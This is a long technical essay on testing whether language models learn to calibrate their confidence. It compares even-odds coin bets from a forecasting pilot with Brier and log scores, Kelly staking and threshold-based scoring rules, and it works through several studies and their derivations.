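# Testing whether language models learn to calibrate: Brier and log scores in place of even-odds bets

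## What it means for a language model to be calibrated, and to learn to be

A probability forecast of a yes/no event is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the forecaster's chance that the event will happen. Weather services make one when they put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. A language model can make one too when asked for a percentage. The event may be an election result, or whether an answer from the model itself or from another model is correct. A forecaster is calibrated when its percentages match how often the events happen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the test for a model's own answers as whether those given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

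One can try to find out how sure a model is by asking it for a probability, or by offering it a bet and watching what it does. If a model is trying to win and takes a bet at even odds, where it wins or loses the same amount, its probability is presumably above one half. But the choice doesn't show how far above, and the size of the stake depends on the model's willingness to take risks as well as its confidence. A stated probability is a definite number that one can check against outcomes, though the model's choices may not follow from it. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had models bet fictional coins on other models' answers, and proposed replacing the bets with scored probability forecasts as a next step, to test "whether LLMs can learn to calibrate". Would that be a better test, and what would count as learning?

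### Reading a table of forecasts

Suppose a model has forecast a hundred events and has used only three different percentages. The numbers are invented.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

This model is calibrated at 20% and 60% but overconfident by 20 percentage points at 90%. That could be bad luck, but probably isn't, because a forecaster calibrated at 90% would see fourteen or fewer successes in twenty only about once in ninety tries. Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts, and it would be much harder to judge here if the row had five forecasts instead of twenty.

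Real forecasts rarely take only three values, so analysts sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that happened. Plotting that share against the average forecast gives a calibration curve, which follows the diagonal if the forecaster is calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between the two, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it. In the table, only the last row has a gap. The gap is 0.20 and the row holds a fifth of the forecasts, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

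Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence each time is calibrated, while a model that gets 90% right but always states 100% is not, because one in ten of its answers is wrong without any warning. Most people would still rather ask the second model, since it is right more often. Calibration lets people rely on the stated percentage when deciding whether to double-check an answer, or whether to act on it when a mistake would be serious.

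In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) report a real example close to the 60% case. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 to pick the winners of American football games over nine weeks. It picked 66.4% of them correctly and estimated its hit rate at 67.1%. Matching averages are a weak form of calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The weekly estimates missed by 9.4 points on average.

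A forecaster can also be calibrated and nearly useless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random event that happened got a higher forecast than a random event that didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

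A model can discriminate between its right and wrong answers while being badly calibrated. In a drawing-recognition game that Cash and colleagues ran, Gemini 1.5 Flash expected to identify about ten sketches out of twenty but identified 0.93 on average. Yet its AUROC was 0.74, so it tended to be more confident about the few sketches it got right. With so few right answers, the AUROC is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.85). *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports a milder case from football forecasts. Models' favoured result came in 73.1% of the time where they rated their overall confidence highest and 49.8% where they rated it lowest, but the rating was still not a calibrated probability of being right. The size of a bet may well be a similar signal, one that carries plenty of information without being a probability.

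A researcher can take a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the next piece of text, or ask the model to write a percentage, which is called verbalized confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that the two methods measure different things and that models are mostly overconfident when they verbalize. A finding that a model is calibrated therefore applies only to the kind of confidence measured and the kind of question asked.

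### Scores, and what makes one proper

A table is useful for inspection, but a test also needs a score for each forecast. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates this score from the stated probability, q, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and y. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are losses, so lower is better.

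What one wants from such a formula is that a forecaster who tries to score well has no reason to shade the number. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability p gives the best expected score, which in one line is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[S(p,y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[S(q,y)] \quad \text{for every } q,$$

where the expectation runs over outcomes that happen with probability p. It is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The forecaster doesn't know the true probability, of course; in practice p is what the forecaster believes, and the rule makes it pay to say so. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. They also note that the literature uses both signs. An influential 2007 paper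 by Gneiting and Raftery treats higher scores as better, and work on training models usually does the same, because training maximises a reward. Putting a minus sign in front turns one convention into the other.

A scoring rule can easily look fair without being proper. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such rule, for comparison with the log score, on questions with four answer options. A model that states confidence c gains c − 0.25 points if its answer is right and loses c − 0.25 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right gains 0.18 points on average if it states 70%, but about 0.30 if it states 99%. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by stating the highest confidence allowed when its chance of being right is above one half, and the lowest when it is below. The paper calls this rule strictly proper, which is a mistake. The rule is an even-odds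 bet whose stake grows with the stated confidence, and as with any even-odds bet, the best choice depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half.

A proper score gives a forecaster an incentive to report the probabilities it believes. It doesn't make those probabilities accurate, and the incentive works only if the forecaster is trying to score well, which can't be assumed of a language model playing for fictional points. A bad score can also have more than one cause. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) had recent models estimate how likely scientific hypotheses were to find support. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses respectably, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster that gives every hypothesis the base rate. Their probabilities were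 so far off that their ability to rank hypotheses barely improved their scores.

### Three things called learning to calibrate

People who say that a model has learned to calibrate may mean that it adjusted its forecasts during a conversation, that somebody trained it, or that somebody corrected its numbers after it produced them. These are quite different achievements, though all three can lower the ECE.

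When a model adjusts in context, its later forecasts depend on a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes in the text it is given. Its weights, the stored numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds to a text, do not change. The adjustment is therefore lost when the conversation ends, unless someone pastes the record into the next one. The hope that models can learn this way rests partly on evidence from people. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) says that feedback can reduce human miscalibration, but that the way it is presented may change what the person or the model ends up optimising.

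The evidence for language models is thinner. Fang and colleagues had four models play fifty rounds of a confidence game under a log score, then placed the record of the game before new questions from other datasets in the prompt. The game alone lowered the average ECE from 0.311 to 0.279. Their headline figure, 0.130, also includes an instruction to reason step by step, which on its own reached 0.166. So the feedback helped, but most of the improvement came from the reasoning. When two of the models played under the improper rule instead, the ECE was only 0.011 worse on average, which makes it doubtful that the models were responding to the incentive at all. The record also contained a label for each stretch of play, such as "overconfident", which a model could follow while ignoring the points.

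Cash and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that models largely fail to learn from experience. In the drawing game, ChatGPT predicted about 13 correct guesses beforehand, made 12.5, and afterwards estimated that it had made 16. But the main round gave no feedback, so "experience" here meant seeing one's own guesses without learning whether they were right. The human players had no feedback either, and their estimates did improve. The result is fair evidence about self-assessment but a poor guide to what happens when models are shown the outcomes.

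Training changes the weights, so the effect lasts into new conversations. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes they already knew, and rewarded each forecast by a proper score. With the log score as reward, the ECE on 965 new questions fell from 0.110 to 0.043. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a similar result for models predicting whether they will answer correctly. Across ten models, stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before fine-tuning and substantially better correlated afterwards. Training can also encourage confident guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this happens when only correctness is rewarded, because a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded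 answer.

Correction afterwards leaves both the model and the conversation alone. Someone collects forecasts with known outcomes, fits a curve from stated to observed frequencies, and passes later forecasts through it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) sets out the common choices. Platt scaling replaces a stated confidence c by

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(c) + b),$$

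where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), σ is the function that undoes it, and a and b are fitted. Temperature scaling allows only a stretch or a squeeze around 50% (b = 0). Isotonic regression fits any staircase that never goes down. For the invented table above, a temperature strong enough to pull 90% down to 70% would also push the perfectly good 20% up to about 37%, whereas a staircase can repair the last row and leave the others as they are.

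Such maps can greatly reduce measured calibration error. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted them on half of a small Llama model's answers to trivia questions and tested them on the other half, where Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.568 to 0.008. But a map can do this by moving nearly every forecast to the average hit rate, and a strictly increasing map never changes how the answers rank. The model itself learns nothing, because only the map is fitted.

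If a model forecasts, sees the outcomes and forecasts again with its weights fixed, the test can show only adjustment in context. An analyst can track that adjustment by computing the calibration error separately for each round, as *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes for conversations generally. The analyst may also fit a map to the forecasts afterwards to see how much of the error was a simple distortion of scale, but the analyst, not the model, makes that correction.

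A model that clearly improves over rounds may have learned that its percentages run too high, or it may have learned facts about what it is forecasting. In Todasco's pilot, the forecasting models apparently picked up that two weaker models tended to fail on large primes. A forecaster that learns this will look better calibrated on the next round of primes without having learned anything about its own confidence. One way to distinguish the two kinds of learning is to change the subject after the feedback, since a general correction should carry over and facts about particular models and primes mostly shouldn't. Fang and colleagues changed the subject, which makes their small gain more interesting than its size suggests.

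A model can appear to have learned its limits when judged by its bets, yet still be overconfident in its stated probabilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming jobs in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. Before each job, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it did the work and saw the result. Over 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about the ideal 50% by the fifth job, and its profits rose. Its average stated probability of success fell only a little, and for every model tested that average was still above 50% at the ninth job. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion, with the model still overestimating its chances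 but becoming more selective about which jobs it accepted.

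## What even-odds bets reveal about a model's confidence, and what they hide

Todasco ran his pilot on 100 mathematics and logic questions whose answers he could verify. About a third were yes/no questions, such as whether 9835109 is prime, and the rest had numerical answers, such as the remainder on dividing 5^96 by 49. Six answering models attempted every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two DeepSeek models, R1 and R2, got between 90% and 97% right. Claude 3 Haiku got 38% right, and Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, got 22%.

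Three forecaster models, Grok, Mistral and Qwen, then predicted whether each answering model had answered each question correctly. They saw the questions and a short description of each answering model (its rough size and what it was good at), but not its name or its answers. Each run had four rounds of 25 questions, and a forecaster made 150 predictions per round, or 600 per run. After each of the first three rounds, the forecaster saw how every answering model had done on every question. Each forecaster did three runs in each of two conditions, for a total of nine runs and 5,400 predictions per condition.

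In the control condition, the forecaster only answered yes or no. In the betting condition, it also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction. It started with 1,000,000 coins, and its total stakes in a round could not exceed its balance. It won the amount staked if the prediction was correct and lost that amount if it was wrong. The forecaster could bet as little as one coin but couldn't decline to bet.

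### Accuracy with and without coins

The forecasters were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't. The p-value is .089, so if betting made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. The improvement over rounds is more striking. From round 1 to round 4, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points in the betting condition and by 2.9 in the control condition (p = .011). Averaging the nine runs round by round gives these figures:

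| Round | Control | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |

The betting forecasters finished about five points ahead but began about four points behind, so nearly half of their extra improvement comes from the bad start. No forecaster had seen any results in round 1, so winning or losing coins can't explain the bad start. Either chance or something in the betting instructions caused it.

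Between rounds, the forecasters seem to have learned mainly which models were weak. Their accuracy was almost the same with betting (91.2%) as without (91.6%) for Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek R2. The gain came from the other three models, for which their accuracy was 71.8% with betting and 66.6% without. Forecasters in the control condition expected Gemma to be right on 48% of the questions, while those in the betting condition expected 29%, much closer to the actual 22%.

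One Mistral run in the betting condition predicted that Gemma and Haiku would fail on all 100 questions and that Sonnet and both DeepSeek models would never fail. Its accuracy in the last three rounds was 80.0%, 88.0% and 89.3%. Another Mistral run and a Qwen run had the same three figures, so all three runs had probably settled on always backing the four strong models and never the two weak ones. Over the whole set, that rule would have been right 86% of the time, higher than any run achieved. A forecaster can follow it without reading the questions or judging how confident to be about each one.

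Todasco puts more weight on the size of the stakes than on accuracy. The 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for bets under 1,000 coins. The stakes therefore carried some information about which predictions would come true. How much they reveal about the forecaster's probabilities depends on how much a sensible player would stake at even odds.

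### What the payoff rewards

Suppose a forecaster thinks its prediction has probability p of being right, and stakes s coins on it. It wins s with probability p and loses s otherwise, so its expected gain is

$$p\,s-(1-p)\,s = s\,(2p-1).$$

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, as with any even-odds bet. In the pilot the forecaster also chose which side to bet on, so it only had to pick the likelier one. Any information about how far p is above 0.5 has to come from the stake.

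The right stake depends on the player's goal. Expected gain is proportional to the stake s, so a player who wants the most coins on average should put as many coins as allowed on the bets with the highest p. If one bet has a 91% chance of winning and another 90%, the player should stake the maximum on the first before staking more than the minimum on the second. The stake then depends on how p ranks among the available bets, and hardly at all on p itself.

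If there is no limit on stakes, maximising expected coins leads to ruin. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of games early but sometimes wrongly. Staking everything each time maximises the gambler's expected capital but eventually leaves the gambler broke. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, the expected capital after ten bets is about six times the starting amount, but the chance of having nothing left is 99.4%.

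Kelly's alternative was to stake a fixed share f of the bankroll, chosen to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth after each bet,

$$p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

The slope of this expression is zero where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. If p is 0.5 or less, the gambler stakes nothing. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler stakes 20% of the bankroll. Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang (2008), in *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game*, find that the bankroll then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run.

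If an observer knows that a player follows the Kelly formula and makes one bet at a time, the observer can calculate the player's estimated chance of winning as p = (1 + f)/2, where f is the fraction of the bankroll staked. But cautious gamblers often stake only half or a quarter of the Kelly amount, and an observer cannot tell from a single bet which fraction a player is using. A stake of 20% of the bankroll implies a 60% chance if the player stakes the full Kelly amount, 70% if the player stakes half of it, and 90% if the player stakes a quarter.

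Even a careful player should not always stake 2p − 1 of the bankroll. Kelly accepts that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler weighs going broke against having a fortune. In his closing example, a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected gain. The pilot was between these cases, since winnings carried over to the next round but there were only four rounds and each bet had a limit. The forecaster was told to maximise its bankroll, but not how much risk to accept.

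Coins also give poor feedback about overconfidence. Take two forecasters whose predictions are each right 74% of the time. The first correctly believes this but is cautious and stakes 1,000 coins on each prediction, while the second believes it is right 99% of the time and stakes 5,000. On average the first gains 480 coins per bet and the second gains 2,400, even though the second is badly miscalibrated. Overbetting can ruin a player who stakes large shares of a bankroll, but when a player spreads small shares over many bets, betting more usually earns more as long as each bet is more likely to win than lose.

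### What the pilot's stakes could have meant

One can compare the pilot's stakes with those of a Kelly bettor who has 1,000,000 coins and a single bet to make. For each stake in the first column of the table, the last column gives the probability estimate that would lead this bettor to choose it.

| Stake in the pilot | Share right | Kelly stake at that share | Probability implied by the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
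| Under 1,000 | about 74% | 480,000 | 50.05% at most |
| 40,000 to 100,000 | about 99% | 980,000 | 52% to 55% |

Judged by the Kelly rule, the forecasters look extremely underconfident, but the comparison is unfair because bets were limited to 100,000 coins. A Kelly bettor who thinks a prediction is 74% likely should stake about 48% of the bankroll, and these bets were less than a thousandth of it. The limit is 10% of the opening bankroll, which a Kelly bettor making a single bet would reach at a probability of 55%, so it hides any increase in confidence beyond that point.

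The budget matters even more than the limit, because a forecaster had to place 150 bets at once. Splitting the opening bankroll equally gives 6,667 coins per bet. Under the single-bet formula, the forecaster would stake 48% of its bankroll on each of many bets, which is impossible. Medo and colleagues show that for M identical simultaneous bets, the Kelly share for each must stay below 1/M, because otherwise losing all of them would bankrupt the gambler.

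When bets differ, there is usually no formula for the best stakes. Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, explain that the direct calculation must cover every combination of wins and losses, which for 150 bets means more than 10^45 combinations. They found a much faster method for independent bets, but it is still a numerical optimisation, and it's hard to believe that a chat model did anything like it before listing its stakes. In three of the betting runs, the forecaster's total stakes even exceeded its bankroll by about 0.2%.

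Suppose, to simplify the pilot, that 100 of the 150 bets have a 94% chance of winning, which is how often the four strong models were right, that the other 50 have a 74% chance, and that all the bets are independent. A Kelly bettor would spread nearly the whole bankroll evenly over the 100 better bets, at about 10,000 coins each, and put the minimum of one coin on each of the other 50. A coin returns 1.88 coins on average on a 94% bet and 1.48 on a 74% bet, and a hundred good bets already spread the risk so well that adding the worse ones doesn't help.

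A player could stake one coin on a prediction it knew had a 74% chance of being right, and would stake the same amount if the chance were 60% or 90%. A small stake may mean that the player was unsure, or only that it had better uses for its money. The 74% figure for small bets is therefore much less informative about calibration than it looks.

A forecaster that maximised expected coins would have placed ten bets at the limit in the first round and the minimum on nearly everything else. Even if its bankroll never grew, it would have placed 40 bets at the limit in each four-round run, or 360 over nine runs. Its bankroll would probably have grown quickly, though. If its favourite bets won 94% of the time, it could have placed about 10, 18, 35 and 66 bets at the limit in the four rounds, or roughly 1,160 over nine runs. The real forecasters placed at most 170 bets at the limit, since only 170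 of their bets were for 40,000 coins or more.

The forecasters therefore didn't bet to maximise their expected coins, although their instructions come close to requiring it. They may have been cautious, or they may have had a rough habit of betting more on predictions that looked safer. We can't tell from the stakes which explanation is right, and neither one gives a way to convert a bet of 5,000 coins into a probability.

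### Stakes can change while confidence stays the same

Psychologists had a similar problem when they used bets to measure people's confidence. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, had thirteen people judge whether a hard-to-see string of letters was a word, then bet high or low on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. As the high bet grew, people chose it less often after correct judgements, though they recognised the words just as well.

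Fleming and Dolan attribute the change to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In their best-fitting model, losses counted 2.74 times as much on average. An analyst could perhaps correct for this if it only made everyone more reluctant to bet high, but for the hardest stimuli, the bets also became worse at separating right judgements from wrong ones. The measure of this separation fell from 0.91 with the £1 bet to 0.50 with the £10 bet.

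Past results can also affect stakes. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, a set of experiments on guessing games, people bet more after a run of losses but did not rate their confidence higher, and their confidence ratings were generally higher after wins. The pilot's forecasters saw their new bankroll after each round, so a forecaster might have changed its stakes because it was winning or losing, without changing its probabilities. Whether language models do this as people do is an open question.

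Some direct evidence shows that models' behaviour can differ from the probabilities they state. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the probabilities stated by capable models are highly informative about their beliefs, but that a model's actions may still be inconsistent with its stated probability and its instructions taken together. In weaker models, the threshold implied by their choices shifted with the framing of a decision, even between supposedly equivalent framings. The paper adds that a risk-averse model could rationally behave differently in betting contexts. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it also makes it harder to infer a probability from a bet.

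### The case for stakes, and what else could explain the results

Todasco argues that fictional money makes models more "legible", though he doesn't claim it makes them smarter. A plain yes looks the same whether the forecaster gives it 55% or 95%, whereas a stake is a number that another program can use. He regards the stake as a confidence signal that takes almost no extra work to get, with no need to ask for probabilities or use a complicated scoring rule. He suggests that the goal of winning coins and the running score kept the forecasters focused on the payoffs. The stake also let them express their confidence without vague phrases about not being entirely sure.

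Bet sizes can still help someone decide which predictions to double-check. They could skip the bets of 40,000 coins or more and expect only about one error in a hundred among them. This works as long as large bets are right more often than small ones, as they were in the pilot, whatever probability a 40,000-coin bet stands for. Several of the objections above are to reading stakes as probabilities, which is a stronger claim than Todasco needs for sorting predictions.

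Still, the large bets were only about 3% of all predictions. Todasco also notes that it was easy to bet heavily on the strong answering models. A prediction that one of them would be right had about a 94% chance of coming true, so much of the gap between 74% and 99% could come from knowing which model was answering. That knowledge is real, but someone could get most of it from a list of the models' past scores.

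The figures for large and small bets pool all the rounds, which may also have inflated the relationship between bet size and accuracy. Accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, and winning forecasters had more coins to stake in later rounds. Large bets may therefore have come disproportionately from rounds in which the forecasters were more accurate anyway. Comparing large and small bets on the same answering model within one round would be a better check. Splitting the stake figures into calibration and the ability to tell good predictions from bad ones wouldn't remove this mixture of rounds.

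Another gap is that the control condition collected only yes-or-no answers, with no measure of confidence, so the stakes were bound to show confidence more clearly. Asking for a percentage next to each prediction would have been no harder than asking for a stake, and might have worked as well or better. Without that comparison, the pilot gives no reason to prefer bets to asking for percentages.

The accuracy comparison is also hard to interpret because the two prompts differed in more than the coins. The control prompt addressed the model as "a careful forecaster" and asked for as many correct predictions as possible. The betting prompt addressed it as "an expert gambler and forecaster" who hoped to earn a lot of coins, and asked for the largest bankroll. Choosing a stake may also have made the forecaster think a little longer about each prediction. Any of these differences could have affected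 accuracy, even if the coins had no effect. The lower start in round 1 makes a difference between the prompts more plausible, though with so few runs it could easily be chance.

Each condition had only nine runs, from three forecasters predicting the same answers to the same questions, so its 5,400 predictions are far from independent. One forecaster's low estimate of a model affects dozens of predictions at once. Todasco ran everything by hand through web interfaces and calls the study underpowered and noisy. He also notes that he did very little to convince the models that the coins mattered, which may have weakened any real effect of the incentive. The result on improvement over rounds is worth trying to replicate, but it is weak evidence that coins help models learn.

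Todasco's proposed follow-up would ask for probabilities, score them with a Brier or log score, and keep the coins as an intuitive form of feedback. A forecaster that thought a prediction 74% likely could then say 74%, regardless of how many better predictions were on the list or how many coins it had left. The coins would still need careful design, because if a forecaster cares about its bankroll, its attitude to risk could again affect the probabilities it states.

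## From one bet to bets at all odds: how Brier and log scores work, and which to choose

The Brier and log scores that Todasco proposed for the follow-up are both strictly proper, and the proofs are short. As before, q is the probability the forecaster states, p is the probability the forecaster believes, and lower scores are better.

### Why the honest number does best

The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Weighting the two cases by p and 1 − p gives the expected score,

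$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The forecaster's report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Any other report gives a worse expected score, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is

$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)},$$

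which is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it. The expected score therefore falls until q reaches p and rises from there. If p is exactly 0 or 1, only one of the two logarithms remains, and the best report is again p.

Subtracting the honest forecaster's expected score from the expected score of some other report gives the cost of misreporting. For Brier this cost is (q − p)². For the log score it is

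$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When q is close to p, the divergence is roughly (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). A small misreport therefore costs about twice as much under the log score as under Brier when p is 50%, 5.6 times as much when p is 90%, and 50 times as much when p is 99%.

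Of the two forecasters whose predictions each came true 74% of the time, the one that was 99% confident earned more from even-odds bets than the one that was 74% confident. If they state their beliefs instead, the overconfident forecaster does worse under both scores. Its expected Brier score is 0.255, compared with 0.192 for the calibrated forecaster, and its expected log score is 1.205, compared with 0.573.

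The term p(1 − p) remains even when a forecaster is honest. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a 99% prediction. A forecaster with easy questions will therefore score better than an equally good one with hard questions, so a fair comparison must use the same questions for both.

### Writing the odds into the question

Whoever sets a bet can move its threshold away from one half by changing the price of a mistake. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the prediction is right and costs t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. The expected gain is

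$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive when p is above t and negative when it is below. With t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1, as in the pilot. With t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9, so only a forecaster that is more than 90% sure should accept.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating such a bet in exam questions for language models. Most benchmarks count right answers and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. That amounts to a threshold of 0, at which a model should always guess. Of ten influential evaluations they reviewed, only one gave even slight credit for admitting uncertainty. Some tests subtract a point for each mistake, but a model can't adjust to a penalty that the prompt doesn't mention. Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if its prompt explains how mistakes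 and refusals count.

In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the prompt offered the bet in another form. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and declining to answer t. Subtracting t from all three amounts and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0, so the incentives are the same. They chose this form because it is easier to understand. If declining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

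They ran the experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a mistake. Each model answered with and without a simple safeguard against made-up facts. With the safeguard, the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined the question if they didn't. These are the average scores at the two lower penalties, with the rule stated in the prompt:

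| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0, safeguard | Penalty 1 | Penalty 1, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

At penalties 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative average at penalty 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although a model should have answered only when its chance of being right was above 75%. At penalty 9, fewer than nine tenths were right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, which is the natural reading. But the models might instead have had a fair idea of their chances and applied the rule badly, though they did generally decline more often as the threshold rose.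 Refusals alone can't show which explanation is right, but stated probabilities would help.

Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at all four penalties. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok, so a developer who wanted high accuracy would have left it out. The gain at penalty 0 deserves less weight because Kalai and colleagues replaced the safeguard there with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers, since declining to answer makes no sense when wrong answers aren't penalized.

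Stating the rule can also change which of two models looks better. Without it, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined most of the rest. When the prompt told both to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so much of the original gap in accuracy came from o4-mini being more willing to guess.

For measuring calibration, a stated threshold has the same weakness as the pilot's even-odds bet, because accepting shows only that p is probably above t. Repeating each question at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 would narrow p down to one of four ranges, but it would take three times as many queries, and a model might decline at 0.75 and then accept at 0.9. No single threshold suits every use, either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit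 for a lift. A forecaster that states a probability has in effect answered for every threshold at once, so the scorer can place all the bets on its behalf.

### Adding up the bets

The sum is easier to follow if each bet is a ticket that costs t dollars and pays one dollar if the event happens. The buyer gains 1 − t dollars if it happens and loses t dollars if it doesn't. These are the amounts in the earlier bet multiplied by 1 − t, so the ticket is still worth buying only when p is above t.

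Nine tickets, priced at 10 cents, 20 cents and so on up to 90 cents, each pay $1 if an event happens. A forecaster states a probability of 74%, and the scorer uses the forecaster's money to buy it every ticket priced below 74 cents. These are the first seven tickets, which cost $2.80 in all. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster ends up $2.80 worse off than someone who knew the outcome in advance and bought nothing. If the event happens, all seven tickets pay off, and the forecaster ends up only $0.30 worse off than someone who knew and bought all nine, because the last two would have earned 20 and 10 cents.

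With nine tickets, 71% and 79% lead to the same purchases, so the forecaster has no reason to choose between them. Tickets at every price remove this slack. If w(t) is the density of tickets around price t, the two losses become

$$S(q,1)=\int_q^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt,\qquad S(q,0)=\int_0^q t\,w(t)\,dt.$$

The first adds up the gains the forecaster missed when the event happened, and the second adds up what it paid for worthless tickets.

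An even-odds bet of fixed size puts every ticket at 50 cents. The Brier score instead spreads the tickets evenly, with w(t) = 2. The integral of 2(1 − t) from q to 1 is (1 − q)², and the integral of 2t from 0 to q is q². The log score uses w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which puts many more tickets near 0 and 1. The integral of 1/t from q to 1 is then −ln q, and the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to q is −ln(1 − q).

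The tickets also give a second proof that these scores are proper, which covers any other way of spreading them. A forecaster that believes p but states a higher q ends up with the tickets priced between p and q, and it expects to lose t − p on each. One that states a lower q misses tickets on which it expected to gain. In both cases the expected cost is

$$\int_p^q (t-p)\,w(t)\,dt.$$

This is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, provided there are tickets in every price range. With w(t) = 2 it equals (q − p)², and with the log weights it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If all the tickets are priced at 50 cents, it is zero whenever p and q are on the same side of one half, so a forecaster that believes the probability is 55% can state 95% without penalty.

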